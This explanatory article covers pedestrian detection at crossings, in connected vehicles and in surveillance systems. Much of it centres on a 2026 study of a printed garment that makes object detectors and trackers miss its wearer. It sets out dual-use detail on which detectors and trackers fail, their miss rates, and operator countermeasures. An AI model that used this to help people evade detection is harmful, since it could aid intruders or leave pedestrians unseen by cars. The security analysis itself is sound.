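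In Manly, a Sydney suburb, thermal cameras detect crowds leaving the ferries, and the signals then give them longer or more frequent greens. According to the NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer*, 34 percent fewer people stepped out on the flashing red signal. The figure comes from a government announcement and measures behaviour, not injuries.

Bellevue's pilot measured detection and traffic but not conflicts. The city had earlier recorded 56 percent fewer conflicts after painting more visible crosswalks, and 42 percent fewer after giving pedestrians a head start over turning cars. Neither change needs a detector, so a city with a limited budget should probably start with them.

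### Warnings to approaching vehicles

A roadside detector can also warn approaching vehicles by radio. This could help a driver whose view is blocked, as in Santa Monica, where a child ran out from behind a large SUV. New York tested such warnings in a pilot with 3,000 city vehicles and 470 roadside units. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022) reports that the pedestrian warning reduced the risk of conflicts, but only in simulation. The 83 percent in the title is a share of the 24 people with impaired vision who tried a separate phone app.

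The warnings may come too late. Talas and colleagues found that the thermal cameras took an average of 1.33 seconds to detect someone who had entered the crosswalk. In that time, a car at 25 mph travels about 15 metres, slightly more than it needs to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier. The radio link and the driver's reaction add further delay.

A warning system could also make drivers less careful. A system that detects 68 percent of pedestrians gives drivers no warning of the other 32 percent. If the system's misses are independent of the driver's, the number of pedestrians both miss is 32 percent of the number the driver alone would miss. But if drivers come to rely on the warnings and miss pedestrians more than about three times as often as before (1/0.32 ≈ 3.1), the system does more harm than good. Talas and colleagues judged that the cameras might not be accurate enough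 for real-time safety functions in a city as busy as New York, and recommended combining them with other sensors.

By the same reasoning, an automated car can safely slow down when a roadside camera reports a person, but it should never speed up because the camera reports nobody.

False alarms can also undermine a warning system. About 40 percent of the drivers surveyed in the New York pilot were concerned about false alerts. Researchers still know little about how drivers respond to pedestrian alerts when some are false, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Warning Modalities and False Alarms* (Alyamani, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

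A correct detection can still produce a misleading warning if its timestamp is wrong. One New York sensor's clock was off by 6 seconds after three days, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Local Validation and Evaluation of Pedestrian Detection Using Thermal Imaging Technology* (2022). In 6 seconds, a car at 25 mph travels 67 metres and a pedestrian can cross two lanes.

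## A printed garment tested against a roadside surveillance camera

In July 2026, Huang, Ren and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing reported in *AdvSerial* that a printed garment can hide its wearer from pedestrian detectors even when the camera looks down from a height, as most surveillance cameras do. They filmed wearers from 3 to 5 metres above the ground, and one detector missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images, or about 75 percent. Some people want to avoid detection by surveillance cameras, although people at a crossing or in front of a car usually want the detector to find them.

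### What surveillance software does with a detection

Surveillance software often starts with the same steps as a self-driving car, detection and tracking. Other programs then analyse each person's path or image, and may check whether someone has entered a closed area, has stayed in one place for a long time or matches a description. If the detector misses someone, the tracker has nobody to follow and the later programs have nothing to analyse. The camera still records the person, so a human watching the video can see them.

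The American company Flock Safety sells a camera called Condor that can turn and zoom. The company's *New AI Video Analytics Features* (2024) describes a mode in which such a camera finds people and vehicles by itself and zooms in to take detailed pictures. Flock Safety's software can also alert security staff when someone enters a restricted area at night. Police in Lakeland, Florida, were using a Condor with video analytics by September 2025, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Lakeland Police Department*.

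Flock says that the zoom mode captures fixed points in time and does not track people continuously, but 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes the Condor as designed to record and track people. The reporters found that anyone could watch the video from at least 60 of these cameras online. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (2026), they report watching one camera follow a man through a car park in Bakersfield, California. Someone may have been steering it by hand, so this doesn't prove that the software was following him.

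France tried similar software on police, railway and city cameras before, during and after the 2024 Paris Olympics. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, lists eight events the software could report, including intrusion into a closed area, dangerous crowding and a person on the ground after a fall. The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), rated the software broadly satisfactory for intrusion and crowd density but very unsatisfactory for falls. A person hidden from the software hardly changes its measure of crowd density, but can enter a closed area without setting off an alarm.

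The committee also had difficulty measuring how many events the software had missed. An operator learns of a miss only if someone watches the video or finds out another way, so a garment that worked might go unnoticed for a long time.

### What the researchers tested

The garment's pattern covers most of the body. The researchers computed it in much the same way as earlier adversarial patches, but included views from above and favoured patterns that caused long runs of misses.

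The researchers mounted the camera 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. The camera, made by the Chinese company Hikvision, only supplied the images. The detectors were publicly available networks trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs. The study therefore doesn't show whether Hikvision's own software would miss someone wearing the garment.

A detector failed if it gave the wearer a confidence score of 0.5 or less, the wrong label or a badly placed box. In one test, a person walked along the camera's line of sight, 5 to 30 metres away. In another, the researchers tested the attack from every side at 3 metres.

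| Detector | At 5 to 30 m in good light | From different sides at 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (2017) and YOLOv3 (2018) | Scores mostly below 0.5 | Missed the wearer from most directions, but almost never from a few directions behind |
| YOLOv5 (2020) | Only occasional correct detections | Missed the wearer more than 80% of the time from the front and sides, less from some angles behind |
| Faster R-CNN (2016) and Deformable DETR (2020) | More reliable close up, worse at medium and long range | Results varied with direction |

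The weak spots behind the wearer are surprising, because in simulation the garment worked at least 95 percent of the time from behind. Folds in the cloth or gaps in the pattern might explain the difference. A second camera across the street could detect someone the first one misses.

The garment is more effective at longer distances partly because distant people are harder to detect in general. The camera's resolution and field of view imply a focal length of about 1,000 pixels, so an adult 30 metres away is only about 57 pixels tall. In poor light, the detectors lost 2 to 5 metres of reliable range even when the person wore ordinary clothes. The garment shortened the range further, especially for the YOLO detectors.

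### Standing still and walking

The researchers also recorded ten videos, half of them indoors, of people moving in different ways. The table shows how often YOLOv5 detected people wearing the new garment or AdvTexture, the whole-garment pattern from 2022. YOLOv5 detected people in ordinary clothes every time.

| Movement | New garment | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 8% | 17% |
| Standing | 9% | 8% |
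| Running | 16% | 49% |
| Turning round | 18% | 22% |
| Swinging the arms | 29% | 61% |
| Walking | 36% | 53% |

The new garment works clearly better than AdvTexture when the wearer is moving, but no better when the wearer is standing still. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker result for walking to limb movement, which hides parts of the pattern and exposes more of the body's shape. But running involves at least as much movement, and the detector found runners less than half as often as walkers. With only ten videos, chance or differences in distance and direction may explain part of that gap.

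A miss rate of 64 percent for walkers sounds high, but it may not be enough to avoid an alarm. Someone who walks 25 metres through the camera's view at 1.4 metres per second stays in view for about 18 seconds. At 25 frames a second, that is roughly 450 frames, and the detector would find the wearer in

0.36 × 450 ≈ 160 frames

if the rate stayed the same throughout. An alarm that requires only one detection, or even five in a row, would probably go off. To stay hidden from it, the wearer would need to avoid detection in nearly every frame.

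An operator could also lower the threshold. The wearer's average score while walking was 0.39, compared with 0.90 in ordinary clothes, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably recover many of the missed frames. But it would also cause more false alarms, which someone would have to check, and too many would defeat the purpose of automating the work.

### Older and newer detectors

All five detectors in the camera tests date from 2020 or earlier, though the simulations included newer ones. YOLOv2 missed 89.7 percent of people wearing the pattern that the researchers computed against it. It missed only 13 to 17 percent of people wearing plain white, plain grey or random patterns, so covering the clothes explains little of the effect.

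The same pattern worked less well on newer detectors. YOLOv8, from 2023, found 64 percent of wearers, and YOLOv10, from 2024, found 67 percent. YOLOv12, from 2025, found 92 percent, about the same share as when people wore the best earlier pattern. The researchers used the smallest version of each detector, and larger versions may be harder to fool.

This makes the garment much less threatening to an up-to-date system than the headline figure suggests. But the researchers computed this pattern against a detector eight years older than YOLOv12, and a pattern computed against YOLOv12 itself might work much better. Many installed cameras also run old software, since a city may keep a camera for ten years.

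The results for Faster R-CNN are harder to interpret. In one comparison, a pattern computed against YOLOv2 hid 79 percent of wearers from Faster R-CNN. In the study's separate transfer test, patterns computed against YOLO detectors hid at most 30 percent. The two tests can't have used the same conditions, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the garment works across different kinds of detector.

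### What misses do to a tracker

Huang and colleagues also tested the pattern against four programs that follow people through a video. The failure rates include failures that occur without any attack.

| Tracker | Failure rate, ordinary clothes | Failure rate, garment | Longest gap in frames, ordinary clothes | Longest gap in frames, garment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 8% | 57% | 10 | 74 |
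| ByteTrack | 8% | 89% | 8 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 15% | 29% | 13 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 5% | 6% | 6 | 8 |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack link a detector's boxes into paths. ByteTrack can also use low-scoring boxes to continue a path, which should help when the detector still finds a person but with low confidence. According to the researchers, the garment pushed the scores below even ByteTrack's lower limit. QDTrack compares the appearance of many regions from one frame to the next, which helped it keep tracking across gaps in detection.

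SiamRPN++ starts with a picture of the target and searches each new frame for the area that resembles it most, so it doesn't need a detection in every frame. A garish garment may make this easier. But someone or something first has to mark the target, and in an automatic system that is usually a detector. SiamRPN++ could therefore help an operator follow a wearer the operator has already noticed.

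Even a short gap in detection can matter if the tracker gives the person a new identity afterwards. Suppose an alarm goes off when someone stays near an entrance for 60 seconds. If the tracker loses a man after 40 seconds and then registers him as a new person, the count starts again. He can stand there for well over a minute without setting off the alarm, even though he was detected most of the time. With ByteTrack, the average number of identity changes rose from 1.0 to 2.1 when people wore the garment.

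### Darkness and the angle of the camera

Darkness also makes detectors miss people who aren't wearing an adversarial pattern. In a separate simulation with a camera looking down steeply from 8 to 12 metres away, the share of people missed without a pattern rose from 5.6 percent to 30.6 percent on a clear night and 26.4 percent in fog. With the pattern computed against YOLOv2, the share was 41.7 percent on a sunny day and 79.2 percent at night. An operator worried about missed people may therefore gain more from better street lighting than from a defence against printed clothes.

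Huang and colleagues advise operators to point cameras down at more than 45 degrees, because the head and shoulders then hide part of the pattern. Their simulation gives only limited support for that figure. The garment worked almost every time up to 60 degrees, and its success rate fell to 57 percent only between 80 and 90 degrees, when the camera was nearly overhead. Such a steep view also covers very little ground. To view people's feet at 60 degrees or steeper, a camera 5 metres up could cover only those within 2.9 metres.

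The researchers also suggest two more practical measures, which are using cameras with overlapping views to cover each other's blind spots and using software that combines evidence over a longer time, so that it can make use of occasional detections. They did not test either measure with several surveillance cameras. They found that the patch-finding defence NAPGuard flagged the garment in only one of 525 images.

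### The case for hiding from cameras

Rachele Didero, founder of the Italian clothing brand Cap_able, argues that people can refuse cookies online but cannot opt out of cameras in the street, according to The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*. Bill Swearingen, an American security specialist who designs clothes under the name noRecognition, calls privacy "a fundamental right". He told reporters he had felt uneasy at a protest because cameras might be tracking the participants, according to TechSpot.

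Police use of these systems gives some support to such worries. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that American police departments have searched Flock's footage for people by description at least hundreds of times. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. La Quadrature du Net, a French campaign group, objects that software that analyses public video gives police a considerable new power of repression and strengthens social norms that exclude the most vulnerable.

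Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), from a Chinese military research academy and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also present adversarial clothing as protection, describing patches as a popular way to preserve privacy. They designed a T-shirt that looks plain black until its wearer switches the pattern on, which is much the same technique that Huang and colleagues call an attack.

It is much less certain whether the clothes on sale provide this protection. In Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist walked past a home security camera in garments from several brands. None of the garments from one brand, and none of the four products from another, triggered its human-detection alert. But software that recognises the positions of a person's joints still detected the journalist. The test was small, with one person and one home camera, and an operator could add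 joint recognition to an existing system.

Swearingen says that his patterns have beaten all 11 publicly available detectors he tried. He also covered a Toyota Yaris with one, drove it past a Flock camera, and told reporters that the test had proved the pattern effective. That test involved a car, not a pedestrian. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* reports that he is still searching for one pattern that works on many detectors at once. The same transfer problem weakened the Beihang garment against YOLOv12.

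Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that there is no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing, and that a software update could defeat even a garment that passed. Didero concedes that her garments cannot work forever, according to The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) warns that people who rely on these techniques may be in great danger if the techniques fail.

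Recorded video makes this problem worse because police can run newer software on the footage months later, so a protester who avoids detection on the day may still be detected. The pattern also makes the wearer easy for a human to spot, and hiding the body from a person detector does not necessarily hide the face from a face detector.

### The operators' case

Organisations that run surveillance cameras want automatic detection because they have far more video than people can watch. The French railway company SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation. Flock makes a similar argument for closed car parks and building sites, where software can raise an alarm when nobody is watching.

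An alarm of this kind leaves a security hole when it misses a person. Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* reports that the researchers who introduced the cardboard patch in 2019 warned that an intruder could use it to get past a camera meant to prevent break-ins. Huang and colleagues see a significant security risk for city cameras too, because even while walking, the wearer of their garment was detected about 64 percent less often than someone in ordinary clothes.

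This is a fair concern, but a burglar would have to avoid detection during the whole approach. An operator can also protect a building with door contacts or infrared beams, which a printed pattern doesn't affect. A city that uses cameras to follow people through open streets has fewer alternatives.

The surveillance company NtechLab said in 2023 that its technology works despite such clothing, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. If that is true, the clothes pose little security risk, but they also don't protect anyone's privacy from NtechLab's software.

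A garment that did work reliably would help both burglars and protesters, because the software cannot detect why someone is wearing it. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, thinks governments might then ban such clothes.

### Being missed by a car

A pattern that hides someone from a surveillance camera might also hide them from a car. Both may use similar detectors, and many city cameras stand beside roads, so someone wearing the pattern to evade cameras would find it hard to keep away from cars. SwRI, an American research institute that develops patterns to trick detectors, lists collision avoidance as one use of detectors that attackers could target.

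No one seems to have published a test in which a production car with working emergency braking approaches someone wearing such a garment. In the closest test from the Beihang study, the researchers digitally added the pattern to recorded driving scenes and ran Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines images from several cameras over time. The detector's miss rate rose from 36.0 to 65.8 percent. An older adversarial T-shirt raised it almost as much, to 64.6 percent. Average precision fell less, from 60 to 52 percent. The test did not include a car's planner or brakes.

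The Beihang pattern was designed for high cameras, but it also worked at level angles in simulation, so it might also prevent a car from detecting the wearer. The simulated collisions and the slow drive towards a chest patch, described earlier, suggest that such patterns are a real danger with some camera-only systems. Those tests don't show how often a modern car would fail, especially one with lidar or radar. An attentive driver would probably notice a brightly patterned outfit sooner than a dark coat.

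Some production cars failed to brake for reflective clothing in the IIHS and AAA tests, which is a practical reason to test adversarial garments on production cars too. Testers could use the same tracks and dummies to compare an adversarial garment with ordinary clothes and with an equally busy pattern that wasn't designed to fool a detector. Without the busy pattern, a car's failure to brake might only be due to the clothing being unusual.

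Anyone who sells clothes as protection from cameras should want this test, since their customers bear the risk. Fixing a failure would be more awkward for sellers, because carmakers could train their detectors on images of the patterns, but camera companies could use the same images to find the people who wear them. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private for this reason, so carmakers don't have them either.
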